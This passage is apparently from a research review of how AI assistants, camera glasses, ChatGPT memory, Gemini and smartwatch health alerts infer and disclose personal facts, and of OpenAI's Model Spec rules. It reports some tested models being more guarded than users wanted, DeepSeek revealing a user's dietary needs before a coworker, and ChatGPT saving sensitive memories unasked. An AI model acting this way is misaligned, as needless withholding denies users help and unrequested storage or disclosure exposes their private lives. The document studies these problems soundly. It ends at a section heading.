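In *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, Warin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked 944 smart speaker owners in Germany and Singapore what the device should say in front of different people. Participants first named their partner, a friend, a coworker and their boss, and the survey put those names into the scenarios. Participants then chose among a vague, a medium and a detailed statement. After a transfer of children's pocket money, for example, the speaker could confirm the transfer, add the amount, or give the amount and the account numbers.

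People in both countries preferred the most detail when alone, then progressively less with a partner, a friend, a coworker and a boss. Compared with being in front of a partner, the odds ratio for choosing a more detailed statement was 0.70 for a boss, 0.83 for a coworker and 0.92 for a friend, though the difference for a friend was small enough to be due to chance. If someone had a 50% chance of choosing a more detailed statement in front of their partner, a ratio of 0.70 would lower that chance to about 41% in front of their boss.

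Those ratios compare people to whom the participant feels equally close. The difference in everyday life is larger because most people are much closer to their partner than to their boss. Closeness explained the preference for less detail with friends, but people were still more guarded around a boss after closeness was taken into account. An assistant that knows only that "a familiar person" is present therefore lacks important information about the relationship.

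Whether the smart speaker contradicted the user mattered more than who was listening. In some scenarios, the user made an excuse and the speaker exposed it, for instance by pointing out that the calendar was empty on the evening the user claimed to be busy. Exposing an excuse had an odds ratio of 0.41 for choosing more detail, enough to lower a 50% chance to 29%. A German participant wrote that "The smart speaker has no business reporting here". A woman who refuses wine "because I'm driving" would object for the same reason if her AI glasses mentioned a pregnancy.

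Warin and colleagues also gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at least two of which are now old. The models generally became more discreet in front of a boss, but their choices, unlike people's, did not differ significantly between the two countries. They were sometimes more guarded than people wanted, as with reminders to walk more. DeepSeek could also be blunt, as when it offered the user a healthier option "Given your dietary needs" in front of a coworker. Claude often sent sensitive messages to the user's phone instead of saying them aloud. Some participants suggested similar solutions, and one wanted the speaker to wait until they were alone.

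Even when an assistant messages the wearer privately, people nearby can overhear the wearer's spoken reply. *SpeechLess* (2026) addresses this with an augmented-reality assistant that accepts a full request, a partial one or no words at all. The assistant uses its memory of places to infer what the wearer leaves unsaid, so the wearer gains privacy from people nearby by letting the assistant store and infer more.

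### Trials and surveys of wearable assistants

Most evidence about smart speakers comes from homes and offices, but people wear glasses almost everywhere. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 wearers and 293 bystanders in China about six places where someone might record with camera glasses. Only 23% of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses, because the group included people who might buy a pair. On a scale of 1 to 7, wearers rated the reasonableness of recording in the street with travel companions at 5.92. Their lowest rating, for recording among strangers at a gym, was 4.17, still slightly above neutral.

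Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses worried less about bystanders' privacy, while bystanders were worried regardless of how much they knew. Experience may make wearers less careful, or people who worry less may be more likely to buy glasses. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish these explanations. Either way, a maker should not assume that a regular wearer will notice when a guest objects to the camera. The questions were about other people's privacy, so the results don't show whether wearers mind what the glasses infer about them.

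Trials of proactive wearables have mostly concerned practical tasks. In *Pro²Assist* (2026), 20 people with an average age of 27 tried augmented-reality glasses that follow a task and offer unprompted guidance at each step. Twelve preferred to get the guidance as text on the display. *VisionClaw* (2026), which describes an always-on agent for smart glasses, reports that repeated audio notifications demand the wearer's full attention, which is a reason to prefer quiet visual cues. Its participants also wanted more feedback during and after a task so they could step in or correct the result. The paper leaves open how to make unprompted help welcome rather than intrusive.

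Tussa and Heredia (2026), in *The Pen*, present a device that looks like a pen and sits behind the ear. The user puts it on for a short session of focused work and pockets it before rejoining other people. They argue that constant availability makes people uneasy about privacy, disruption and when the system is active. In an exploratory study, these clear boundaries affected people's social comfort and sense of control. The device cannot detect something important between sessions, such as a pan on fire.

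Counting how often people accept suggestions would not show which approach is better. Gao and colleagues point out that a wearer may want detailed guidance while learning a task and only occasional reminders later, so an assistant shouldn't treat every dismissal as a permanent preference. They would also measure whether people notice mistaken help and can correct it without stopping what they're doing. For private inferences, such a test would have to include cases where the assistant uses an inference without mentioning it.

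### Do people want to hear about their health or mood?

Many people can imagine wanting help with their health. In the survey by Tabassum and colleagues, participants suggested that an assistant could explain symptoms, order a pill organizer, offer to book a doctor's appointment or call for help if it heard "kill oneself". They considered conversations about health more sensitive than those about shopping, travel or food, but were not significantly less comfortable letting the assistant use the health conversations. They were less comfortable letting it use conversations about relationships than those about health.

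The smart speaker study shows how much preferences vary within the subject of health. The table gives the most common choice in each situation, or both choices where Singapore (S) and Germany (G) differed.

| Message | Alone at home | Partner | Friend | Coworker | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet suggestion | Vague | Vague | Vague | Vague | Vague |
| Medicine reminder | Medium | Medium | S: vague, G: medium | Medium | S: vague, G: medium |
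| Step goal reminder | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | S: vague, G: detailed | Vague |

People most often chose the vague diet suggestion even when nobody else could hear it. Privacy from others cannot explain that choice, so they may have disliked a machine commenting on what they eat. But they were happy to hear details of their step goal in front of a friend. A setting that switches all "health" messages on or off would not allow for these differences.

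The messages were also mostly reminders of things the speaker already knew, rather than news of a suspected illness. None of these studies asked wearers whether their glasses should tell them about a possible disease. The genetic survey that Berkman cites supports urgent warnings more strongly than it supports everyday remarks about health.

There is less evidence on mood. A participant in the ChatGPT study saw an inference about how she had persevered while caring for someone and taking demanding courses. She said she had not expected to see it and that it was "bringing back memories of those struggles," and she later reported both interest and distress. In the simulated trial, by contrast, one participant thought a sufficiently smart assistant could interrupt an argument and suggest that the couple spend time apart. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports its result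 in its title, which is a reason for an assistant to offer emotional support and let the user decide whether to accept it.

### Kind of fact, accuracy, company and benefit

No study here varied all four influences in one experiment, but some comparisons are possible. Benefit has the most consistent support. In the survey by Tabassum and colleagues, a service's usefulness predicted willingness to share better than the sensitivity of the conversation did. Comfort was also a better predictor than sensitivity, but asking people whether they are comfortable sharing something is almost the same as asking whether they would share it.

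Comfort also correlated more strongly with usefulness in the ChatGPT study (0.61, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) than with accuracy in the phone study (0.26). However, participants in the phone study got no service in return, and people who already feel comfortable with an inference may be more inclined to call it useful.

Accuracy and benefit are also hard to separate, because a wrong inference is rarely useful. In the ChatGPT study, the two had a correlation of 0.65. People considered some inferences accurate but not worth knowing, so accuracy alone does not make an inference useful. Their discomfort with wrong inferences suggests that accuracy is usually necessary.

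In the smart speaker study, the odds of choosing more detail were much lower for messages about health (odds ratio 0.20) and money (0.15) than for messages about bus times. Some of this difference is probably due to how useful the details were, not to the topic. The detailed bus message gave the line and arrival time, which a traveler needs, while one of the detailed money messages read out account numbers.

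The recipient of the information had the largest effect on permissions in the ChatGPT study. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when other companies' tools used it to act for the user. The kind of fact had a smaller effect. When the AI company used the inference, comfort ranged from 3.11 for facts about relationships to 4.17 for interests. Each recipient was paired with a different purpose, so people may have been responding to the purpose as much as to the recipient.

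It seems most likely that accuracy and benefit largely determine whether people accept an inference, and that the audience determines whether an assistant may repeat it. The kind of fact matters most when the inference is correct, because people then object to how sensitive the fact is rather than to errors.

### What people say and what they do

People's general statements about privacy are a poor guide to their choices. Singaporean participants reported slightly more concern about privacy than Germans but chose messages that revealed more. Across both countries, each extra point of concern on a seven-point scale lowered the odds of choosing more detail by only 9%. In the simulated trial, someone who claimed to be "pretty much an open book" soon added that the assistant should not use a social security number.

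The same trial offered a page where participants could review what the assistant had shared. Many said they would use such a feature, but only a minority opened it during the sessions, mostly out of curiosity. A settings page that lists an assistant's inferences could also go mostly unopened. Participants were better at protecting their data when a suspicious request appeared in front of them. When an unrelated app, such as one for bedtime stories, asked to use the last thing they had said, they refused in more than three-quarters of cases. They tended to assume the request was a bug rather than an attempt to collect data.

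Seeing inferences about themselves can change what people say about privacy. After using the app built by Radway and colleagues, participants were less comfortable granting apps access to their data, especially their photos, and 52% said they would handle permissions differently, but the researchers did not check whether they did. The study also had no comparison group, and participants may have exaggerated their concern because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. One participant interviewed by Zhang and colleagues knew how to hide personal details in images but took no precautions.

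### Imagined devices and missing people

Some questions were too unfamiliar for people to answer reliably. About half the participants in the ChatGPT study did not distinguish advertisers from tools that act on a user's behalf, and one had to ask what "third-party tools" meant. German smart speaker owners found it less plausible that a device would contradict their excuses than that it would give ordinary reminders. They clearly disliked the idea, but they did not have to weigh that dislike against months of useful service. The survey by Tabassum and colleagues may instead understate people's objections, because the recordings were of other people's lives and participants risked nothing by sharing them.

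Trials avoid some of these problems but include only people who are willing to take part. About half of those eligible for the phone study did not accept or consent, which probably removed some of the people who care most about privacy. The participants were poorer than the general population, with 29% earning under $25,000 a year. In the camera glasses survey, by contrast, more than 80% had a university degree, and the wearers came from enthusiast groups and brand communities.

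Warin and colleagues accepted only people who had a job and lived with a partner. This made the scenarios realistic but excluded people who live alone and most retired people. The study also doesn't show how much a person with a controlling partner would want the speaker to say in front of that partner. None of the larger studies specifically recruited people who were hiding a pregnancy or a stigmatized illness, although a careless remark could harm them most.

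The studies also included few older people. People aged 65 and over made up 8.6% of the phone study, compared with 22.9% of American adults, and nobody in the ChatGPT study was older than 54. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes a three-day trial designed for older adults. They talked to a voice assistant about their mood, memory, physical health and social life, and rated how comfortable they were with it sharing personal data with clinicians and care partners. The researchers had told them that only the research team could access their data, which a commercial assistant may not be able to promise.

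## Observations of products in use

Some products on sale have kept notes on their users or sent them health warnings for years. Unlike assistants in a trial, they have worked without users knowing that researchers are interested in the products' behavior. The most detailed evidence comes from ChatGPT, whose users can download the notes it keeps about them, and from smartwatches, because Apple had to submit test results for its health alerts to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both products turn everyday data into statements about a person, although neither is a pair of camera glasses.

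### What ChatGPT writes down

OpenAI announced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024. The system saves short notes, such as "User is learning Python", and can add them to later conversations. Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the notes that came from it, as Garimella points out in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*

Garimella collected ChatGPT histories that 1,200 people had donated for research. Of these people, 766 had at least one memory, for a total of 12,112 memories. GPT-5 labeled each memory by content. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Names appeared in 14.6%, locations in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%. Only 84 memories (0.7%) fell into a "highly sensitive" group that covered subjects such as addiction, immigration status and domestic violence, but they belonged to 46 people,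 or 6% of those with any memories. Garimella also found 23 medical records, including fertility treatments and drug names with doses.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States. It found that 7% of the memories contained what EU data protection law calls special-category data, which includes health, religion and ethnicity, despite OpenAI's stated policy of not storing sensitive details unless asked. That is ten times Garimella's 0.7%, probably in large part because the legal category is much broader. For example, a note about hay fever would count as health data without being highly sensitive. More than half of the participants had at least one special-category memory, and 35% had at least one about health.

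Dash and colleagues also report that 52% of the memories contained psychological information. Their definition includes preferences and goals, so this information is usually less intimate than it sounds. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological memories recorded a desire, while 14% (about 7% of all memories) recorded an emotion. Some of the emotional memories were very personal, such as a note that the user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family. Garimella also had GPT-5 label psychological inferences, but does not give their share.

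ChatGPT created almost all of these notes without being asked. Dash and colleagues found that users had asked for only 4% of them, and Garimella found signs of a request in only 0.6%. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save". This search would miss some requests, perhaps especially those in other languages, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion.

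#### Stated or inferred

Most of the notes repeated something the user had said. GPT-4o compared each note with the user's earlier chats and classified 77% as restating or summarizing them, 14% as following logically from them, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." Some of the notes classified as unsupported probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access.

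The paper's abstract gives a more favorable figure, describing 84% of memories as "directly grounded in user context". That number measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, so a wrong conclusion in the user's own words would score well. The history also includes earlier memories, so one mistaken note can appear to support the next.

For camera glasses, the share of inferred notes would probably be much higher, since a picture of a kitchen counter contains no statements about its owner. The wearer would also lose the protection of rewording, because nobody can reword what a camera captures. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword revealing questions before the user sends them, for example by changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer linked the sensitive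 fact to the user.

Garimella found that 5.8% of memories contained identifying details about someone other than the user, including children's ages and ex-partners' behavior. One example in the post is "User's wife Maria is pregnant with their second child". Combined with notes that give the user's city and employer, this could be enough to find the family online.

#### How far to trust the labels

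Both audits relied on language models to sort the memories. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass. It took a few hours and cost less than $10, and the post reports no systematic check by people. Dash and colleagues had two researchers label 100 memories for personal and special-category data. The researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time. The 74% figure is unimpressive because the model found neither kind of data in most memories, and someone who answered "neither" every time would have agreed with it more than 80% of the time.

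The researchers and the model agreed 93% of the time on the psychological categories, so the 52% figure is more reliable than the 7%. But agreement on a label does not show that the note is true. Garimella reports that 8% of the 577 people with at least three memories depended on ChatGPT for mental-health support. GPT-5 inferred this from a few saved notes, so the figure rests on unverified inferences of the kind the audit was meant to study.

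### Google's list of its own mistakes

In January 2026, Google released a test version of Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. One person's emails and photos often exceed what the model can process at once, so the system selects the pieces that seem relevant to each question. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists the mistakes Google knows about. It doesn't report how often they happen and explains only some of their causes.

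**One interest dominates the response.** Google calls this "tunnel vision". Someone who likes coffee shops asks for help planning a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of coffee shops. A well-documented interest is easy for the system to find, and the model then treats it as a requirement, as laboratory tests of over-personalization also found. Continuous sensing could make this worse, because time spent near something is a poor measure of how much a person likes it. A barista's smart glasses would record coffee for eight hours a day, but they might also show that the barista never visits cafés on vacation.

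**The model attributes a relative's tastes to the user.** It may suggest heavy metal concerts to someone who bought tickets to one as a birthday present for a brother, because the receipt in the inbox shows only who paid. Glasses could correct this mistake by recording the brother opening the present. But they also record everything else in a shared home, and a pendant picks up the opinions of everyone in the room. Radway and colleagues found the same kind of mix-up even in data from people's own phones.

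**A divorce or death goes unnoticed.** Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. A long marriage can leave thousands of emails and photos, while its end may leave only a few, so most of the evidence still suggests they are together. An assistant that listens at home could notice within days that one voice was missing. But the partner might be dead, in the hospital or away for work, and a wrong guess could be very hurtful. Even a correct guess might bring up a separation that the user has told nobody about. The assistant can stop suggesting anniversary dinners without knowing why the voice is missing.

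Some other errors arise because Gemini sees records of events rather than the events themselves. If a user buys a book and returns it the next day, Gemini may still recommend the sequel because the purchase confirmation is in the inbox. A camera could help by showing that the book is not on the shelf, but it could also introduce new mistakes about timing, for instance if an old appointment letter is still on the fridge.

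Users' corrections may suffer the most from continuous sensing. In Google's example, a user says "I don't usually eat steak," but Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week later. A wearable assistant would keep collecting evidence that seems to contradict her. If she cooks steak for her family every Friday, each dinner could lead the assistant to infer again that she eats it. To prevent this, the maker would have to store her correction permanently and give it priority over any inference from sensor data.

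### Smartwatch alerts for an irregular heartbeat

Smartwatch health alerts are the closest thing in wide use to an assistant that volunteers an unstated fact. Watches from Apple, Fitbit and Huawei can warn their owners of possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often causes no symptoms but raises the risk of a stroke. An optical sensor measures the pulse at the wrist. In a large study of Apple's version, the watch checked the pulse for one minute every two hours. If the pulse was irregular, the watch checked every 15 minutes, and it sent an alert when five out of six checks were irregular, according to Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*

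In the test that supported the FDA's clearance of Apple's alert, participants also wore a patch that recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. According to a summary of the clearance by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, the alert identified 124 of 140 people with atrial fibrillation (a sensitivity of 88.6%) and did not go off for 290 of 292 people without it (a specificity of 99.3%). Because there were only two false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could easily be two or three times the rate observed.

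About a third of the people in that analysis had atrial fibrillation, a far higher share than among ordinary watch owners. Johnson and colleagues consider the alert's sensitivity in the wider population unknown, because the large studies did not monitor everyone continuously for comparison. A watch can miss short episodes and ones that occur while the wearer is moving. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, November 2026) reported that two watches could detect the condition in people who had recently had a stroke, but their sensitivity depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long people wore the watch.

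Few users get an alert. Over a typical four months, 0.5% of the 419,297 people in the Apple study received one, as did 1.0% of the 455,699 in a similar Fitbit study. In a Huawei study of 187,912 people, 0.23% received one. Among people aged 65 and older, the share was 3.1% in the Apple study and 3.6% in the Fitbit study.

It is harder to say how many of these alerts were correct. Apple and Fitbit offered ECG patches to people who received an alert, but only about one in five returned them. In the Apple study, 34% of the returned patches showed atrial fibrillation. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that when a new alert came while someone was wearing the patch, the ECG confirmed it 84% of the time. The condition comes and goes, so a patch that arrived days after the first alert could easily miss it, and the 34% probably understates how many alerts were correct. The 84% covers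 only people who had another alert during the week they wore the patch.

The benefit is clearest for older people at high risk of a stroke. In *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*, Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 437 such patients in the Netherlands to six months with a watch or to standard care. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the standard-care group, or one extra diagnosis for every 14 people who wore a watch. More than half of the patients diagnosed in the watch group had no symptoms, so they would have had little reason to see a doctor.

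These patients had much more support than someone who buys a watch on their own. Two nurses reviewed every ECG within 24 hours and consulted a cardiologist about suspicious ones, according to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*. The watch data suggested atrial fibrillation in 37 people, and doctors confirmed it in 20. Without the review, the other 17 might have believed they had a heart condition. The trial was too small to show whether earlier diagnosis prevented strokes.

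### Smartwatch alerts for high blood pressure

The FDA cleared the Apple Watch's alert for high blood pressure in September 2025. A machine-learning model checks 30 days of pulse data for signs of the condition, since the watch does not measure blood pressure. The result is therefore an inference, just like inferring a pregnancy from a bottle of vitamins.

For the main test, 1,863 people without a previous diagnosis wore a watch and measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. FDA (2025) documents put the alert's sensitivity at 41.2% and its specificity at 92.3%. At the study's rate of high blood pressure, 31.4%, about 71% of alerts would be correct. The same numbers imply that the watch would alert about 18% of people:

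0.412 × 0.314 + 0.077 × 0.686 ≈ 0.18

| | Irregular heartbeat | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 41.2% |
| Specificity | 99.3% | 92.3% |
| People in the main analysis | 432 | 1,863 |
| Share alerted | 0.5% over about four months | About 18% over 30 days (calculated) |

The share of people alerted was measured among ordinary watch owners for the irregular heartbeat alert but in the test group for the blood pressure alert, so the two shares are only roughly comparable. Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?* questions whether participants in the blood pressure study followed the measurement instructions and whether they could see the watch's notifications.

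In a smaller two-year study that examined six separate 30-day periods, about 14% of people without high blood pressure received an alert at some point. If each period had carried an independent 7.7% chance of a false alarm, 38% would have received one. The false alarms tended to affect the same people repeatedly. Some of them probably had blood pressure just below the cutoff, since only 7.5% of people with fully normal readings received an alert.

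#### What an alert means for different people

In February 2026, Jordana Cohen, Adam Bress and colleagues published an estimate of what the alerts would mean for American adults who did not know they had high blood pressure. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) gives the results for several groups:

| Group | Chance of high blood pressure before | After an alert | With no alert |
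|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and older | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

An alert multiplies the odds of having hypertension by 5.35, and no alert multiplies them by 0.64, according to AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*. The table's results fit these multipliers for every group. But in Apple's study, the alert was less sensitive in people under 60, so the absence of an alert may be even less informative for young adults than the table suggests.

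For someone under 30, a high blood pressure alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but it may still be worth sending. The user's next step is to measure their blood pressure with a cuff at home for a week and talk to a doctor. A false alarm therefore does little harm compared with untreated high blood pressure, which keeps the threshold in Horvitz's rule low. The cuff readings also show whether the alert was right, whereas an assistant that suspects its user is depressed or losing faith in a religion has no comparable test to suggest.

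Another advantage of the watch over an assistant that comments on whatever it notices is that the user sets up the blood pressure feature in advance and knows which condition the alerts concern. Apple's experience therefore supports specific, tested warnings that people have chosen to receive, but provides little evidence of how they would react to an unexpected remark from their glasses.

### False reassurance and needless worry

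The blood pressure alert misses about 59% of people with hypertension, and its FDA clearance warns that "the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension". Even so, a 65-year-old who has worn the watch for months without an alert might skip a blood pressure check, although the chance of having hypertension would still be about one in three. The 2026 analysis warned of this danger, but it calculated probabilities and did not follow watch owners, so it does not show how many people are falsely reassured.

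A general assistant could make this problem worse. If it often comments on a user's health, the user may assume it would have mentioned anything serious. The maker of a watch can at least state which condition its alert covers and how many cases it misses, but an assistant that might notice a mole one day and a cough the next would have no single miss rate.

The evidence on whether smartwatches make users worry is mixed. USC's *An Apple (Watch) a Day* describes a 2020 case in which repeated heart notifications led to many unnecessary visits to doctors and emergency rooms. *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, an interview study, suggests that doctors who give patients a watch to record their heart rhythm could hide its automatic results to reduce anxiety. The watch would still collect the data, but a professional would decide what to tell the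 patient.

In the Dutch trial, 5.9% of the watch group visited an emergency department, compared with 8.3% of the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the watches led worried patients to make more emergency visits. The nurses may be part of the reason, since patients knew that someone would look at each recording within a day.

Alerts can also affect people who don't own a watch. Johnson and colleagues estimate that if all smartwatch users alerted to an irregular heartbeat wore an ECG patch for a week, clinics would have to analyze 31 million days of recordings. They argue that the clinics' time might be better spent on patients with a clearer medical need.

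### Remarks that helped or unsettled people

The best-known helpful case comes from Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on personalization. She told Axios (*ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, July 2025) that a nurse had suggested four vaccinations for an upcoming trip. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. The help was valuable, but Wadsworth Kaplan had asked for vaccine advice and supplied the lab results herself. She was also describing her own company's product, and the story doesn't show whether the nurse would have suggested the fifth vaccine after seeing the same results.

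A remark can be accurate and relevant but still unsettling. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026) describes asking an AI assistant about a child's rash. The assistant answered, then added, "Are you asking about one of your patients, or one of your grandchildren?" Blashki, a doctor, was taken aback that it had remembered his grandchildren. The question had a practical purpose, since a doctor may need different advice for a patient than for a relative, but "Who is this for?" would have served that purpose without bringing up his family.

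Blashki also received a summary of a year's conversations, along with a picture of objects from his life. He found it "uncomfortably" accurate, and was troubled that he had accepted it without question. If other users react the same way, asking them to confirm an inference will not reliably catch mistakes, especially about personality or mood, which people cannot measure as they can blood pressure.

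Outdated information can be painful even when an assistant doesn't put it into words. The Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, and it drew a wedding ring although the reporter was no longer married. Axios compares this with a case from about a decade earlier, when Facebook showed the blogger Eric Meyer an automatic "Year in Review" with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died. To spare him, Facebook needed to know that she had died, or to ask before showing the pictures. Better inference about who was in them would not have helped, because the pictures were genuine.

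These stories show that such things can happen, but not how often, because nobody counted the remarks that users welcomed, ignored or forgot. People are also more likely to publish a striking experience than a dull one, and both Blashki and the Axios reporter told theirs while writing about AI memory. The stories also don't show whether the same users would have preferred an assistant without memory.

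Anecdotes are least useful for judging silent use, because users can't complain about what they don't notice. The developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to put a pelican costume on his dog in a photo, and the result also included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. He could ask because the sign was visible, but he might never have known if the same memory had only changed which restaurants ChatGPT recommended.

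## What the companies' published rules say

Whether ChatGPT should have used an old mention of Half Moon Bay depends partly on what its maker wants it to do. OpenAI (2025) describes this in the Model Spec, a long public document of instructions for its models. Many include short examples that compare a good reply with a bad one. Google's main rule on sensitive inferences is a single sentence in its announcement of Personal Intelligence.

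OpenAI gives every instruction in the Model Spec a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. Developers and users can override a user-level rule, but only explicitly. Context or a user's history can override a guideline even without an explicit instruction. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

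| Rule in the Model Spec | Level | Decision it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Don't make unprompted personal comments | Guideline | Volunteering |
| Highlight possible misalignments | Guideline | Volunteering |
| Do not lie | User | Silent use |
| Uphold fairness | Root | Silent use |
| Try to prevent imminent real-world harm | Root | Volunteering |
| Do not reveal privileged information | Root | Onward disclosure |

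These rules describe how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave, but the company acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) called the Model Spec a "north star" and presented tests that measure how well the models follow it.

The wording discussed here dates from October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The August 2026 revision covered relationships with teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what the assistant can do. The summaries of these revisions don't mention a change to the rule on personal comments, though both refer to small edits without listing them.

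### Unrequested personal comments

The guideline tells the assistant not to make personal observations about the user that the user did not ask for. OpenAI illustrates it with three requests:

- **The weather.** A user asks for today's forecast. The assistant should give it without adding that the day is perfect for someone with the user's sense of style.
- **A television in the background.** A user wants help with an algebra problem while a television is on. The assistant should start on the algebra and not suggest turning the television off.
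- **Traditional attire.** A user whose video shows them in traditional attire asks for dinner recipes. The assistant should ask which cuisines or ingredients they prefer. It should not suggest recipes from the culture it has inferred from the outfit.

The last example closely resembles the prenatal vitamins case, since in both the wearer asks for dinner ideas and the picture shows a revealing detail. By analogy, the assistant should not congratulate the wearer or mention the bottle. It could ask whether there is anything she would rather not eat, which is the least revealing of the questions considered earlier.

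The example is less clear about whether an assistant may act on a guess without mentioning it. In the bad reply, the assistant chooses recipes because of the outfit and says so. OpenAI calls this "presumptuous and potentially offensive", but doesn't specify whether the problem is the guess or the announcement. If it is the announcement, the assistant could offer the same recipes without giving a reason. If it is the guess, silence would only make the mistake harder to notice. The guideline's wording covers observations and comments, which suggests that the announcement is the problem. The good reply suggests that the guess is, because the assistant asks about the user's tastes instead of guessing them.

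OpenAI labels the television remark a presumptuous judgment, even though it is probably true, concerns the room more than the person, and might help the user concentrate. The guideline is therefore stricter than it first appears, because a small benefit is not enough to justify a remark.

But the guideline has the lowest level of authority, so the maker of an emotional-support pendant built on OpenAI's models could instruct them to comment on the owner's mood. Personalization can weaken the guideline too. OpenAI promises that personalization in its own consumer products will never override principles above the guideline level, a promise that doesn't cover this one. Some flexibility is sensible, because a person who often asks her glasses how she looks may like an unrequested compliment. But the model might mistake a weak hint for an invitation. If the wearer once chatted happily about wanting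 children, for example, it might remark on the vitamins.

### Speaking up about a user's goals

By contrast, under "Highlight possible misalignments," OpenAI wants the assistant to point out briefly when a conversation seems to be heading against the user's long-term goals, and then respect the user's decision. In one example, a user who is fed up with missing promotions asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. The assistant recalls that the user is saving for a home, warns that quitting could delay this, and suggests alternatives. OpenAI counts writing the letter straight away as a violation.

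Some users would find that reply irritating because they asked for a letter and got career advice. But the user had told the assistant about the savings goal, and the warning is directly relevant to the request. An assistant that infers a goal from objects in someone's home has a much weaker reason to interrupt.

The two guidelines have equal authority, and they overlap. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users' long-term goals include learning. A television probably makes it harder to learn algebra, which might seem a reason to mention it, but the television example requires silence. The examples are consistent if the assistant should speak when the stakes are high and the user has stated the goal, and stay silent when the stakes are low or it would have to guess. OpenAI does not state that rule. It tells the assistant to resolve conflicts by considering higher-level instructions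 and the overall purpose of the situation, which leaves much to the model's judgment.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen asks for a cocktail recipe. If she has told the assistant that she is pregnant and wants to avoid alcohol, the guideline on misalignments supports a private reminder. If the assistant has seen only the bottle, it is guessing both that she is pregnant and that she wants to avoid alcohol, and the guideline on personal comments should take priority. The assistant could still offer one recipe with alcohol and one without, as a bartender might for any customer.

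### Visible danger

In an emergency, a root-level rule takes precedence over both guidelines. It requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, and it specifically covers live video. If the assistant sees something that could soon injure or kill the user, it should interrupt, even if a developer has told it to speak only when spoken to.

In one of OpenAI's examples, someone is working under scaffolding that looks likely to fall. The assistant should mention that the scaffolding looks unsteady and ask the person to be careful. In another, a user leaves food on a lit stove and walks out of view. The assistant should say nothing at first, but warn the user once dark smoke rises from the pan. OpenAI treats warning the user before there is smoke and failing to mention the smoke as equally clear violations.

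The initial silence is compatible with Horvitz's rule. People often leave a pan for a minute, and the chance of a fire is usually far below the threshold of about 5% that the invented numbers gave for a gas leak. Users would also learn to ignore frequent warnings. OpenAI gives no probability and asks only for a "sufficient signal" that the danger is imminent.

OpenAI's stove example assumes that the camera stays in the kitchen, so a maker of glasses can't simply copy it. The assumption makes sense for a phone propped on the counter, but glasses leave the room with their wearer, so the assistant would never see the smoke. To prevent the fire, it would have to store the fact that the stove was lit, though she had not asked it to, and remind her after a few minutes, before it had any sign of danger.

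The word "imminent" also excludes many health problems, such as melanoma, which can kill someone but not within minutes. If the glasses' camera picks up an odd mole in a mirror, mentioning it would be an unrequested personal observation, which the guideline discourages. The guideline on misalignments gives little reason to speak, because a person who asks for directions is not doing anything that conflicts with her goals. A model might make an exception because of the danger, but none of OpenAI's examples covers a serious, slow-moving danger that the user has not raised. Most of the dermatologists surveyed by Wang, Korta and colleagues would have spoken up about a possible melanoma.

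When a user asks about a symptom, OpenAI wants the assistant to give information without a firm diagnosis. For example, it should tell someone who gets dizzy on standing about common causes and when to see a doctor, but should not say "You have orthostatic hypotension." A remark about a mole could likewise suggest that a doctor look at it.

#### When the wearer cannot respond

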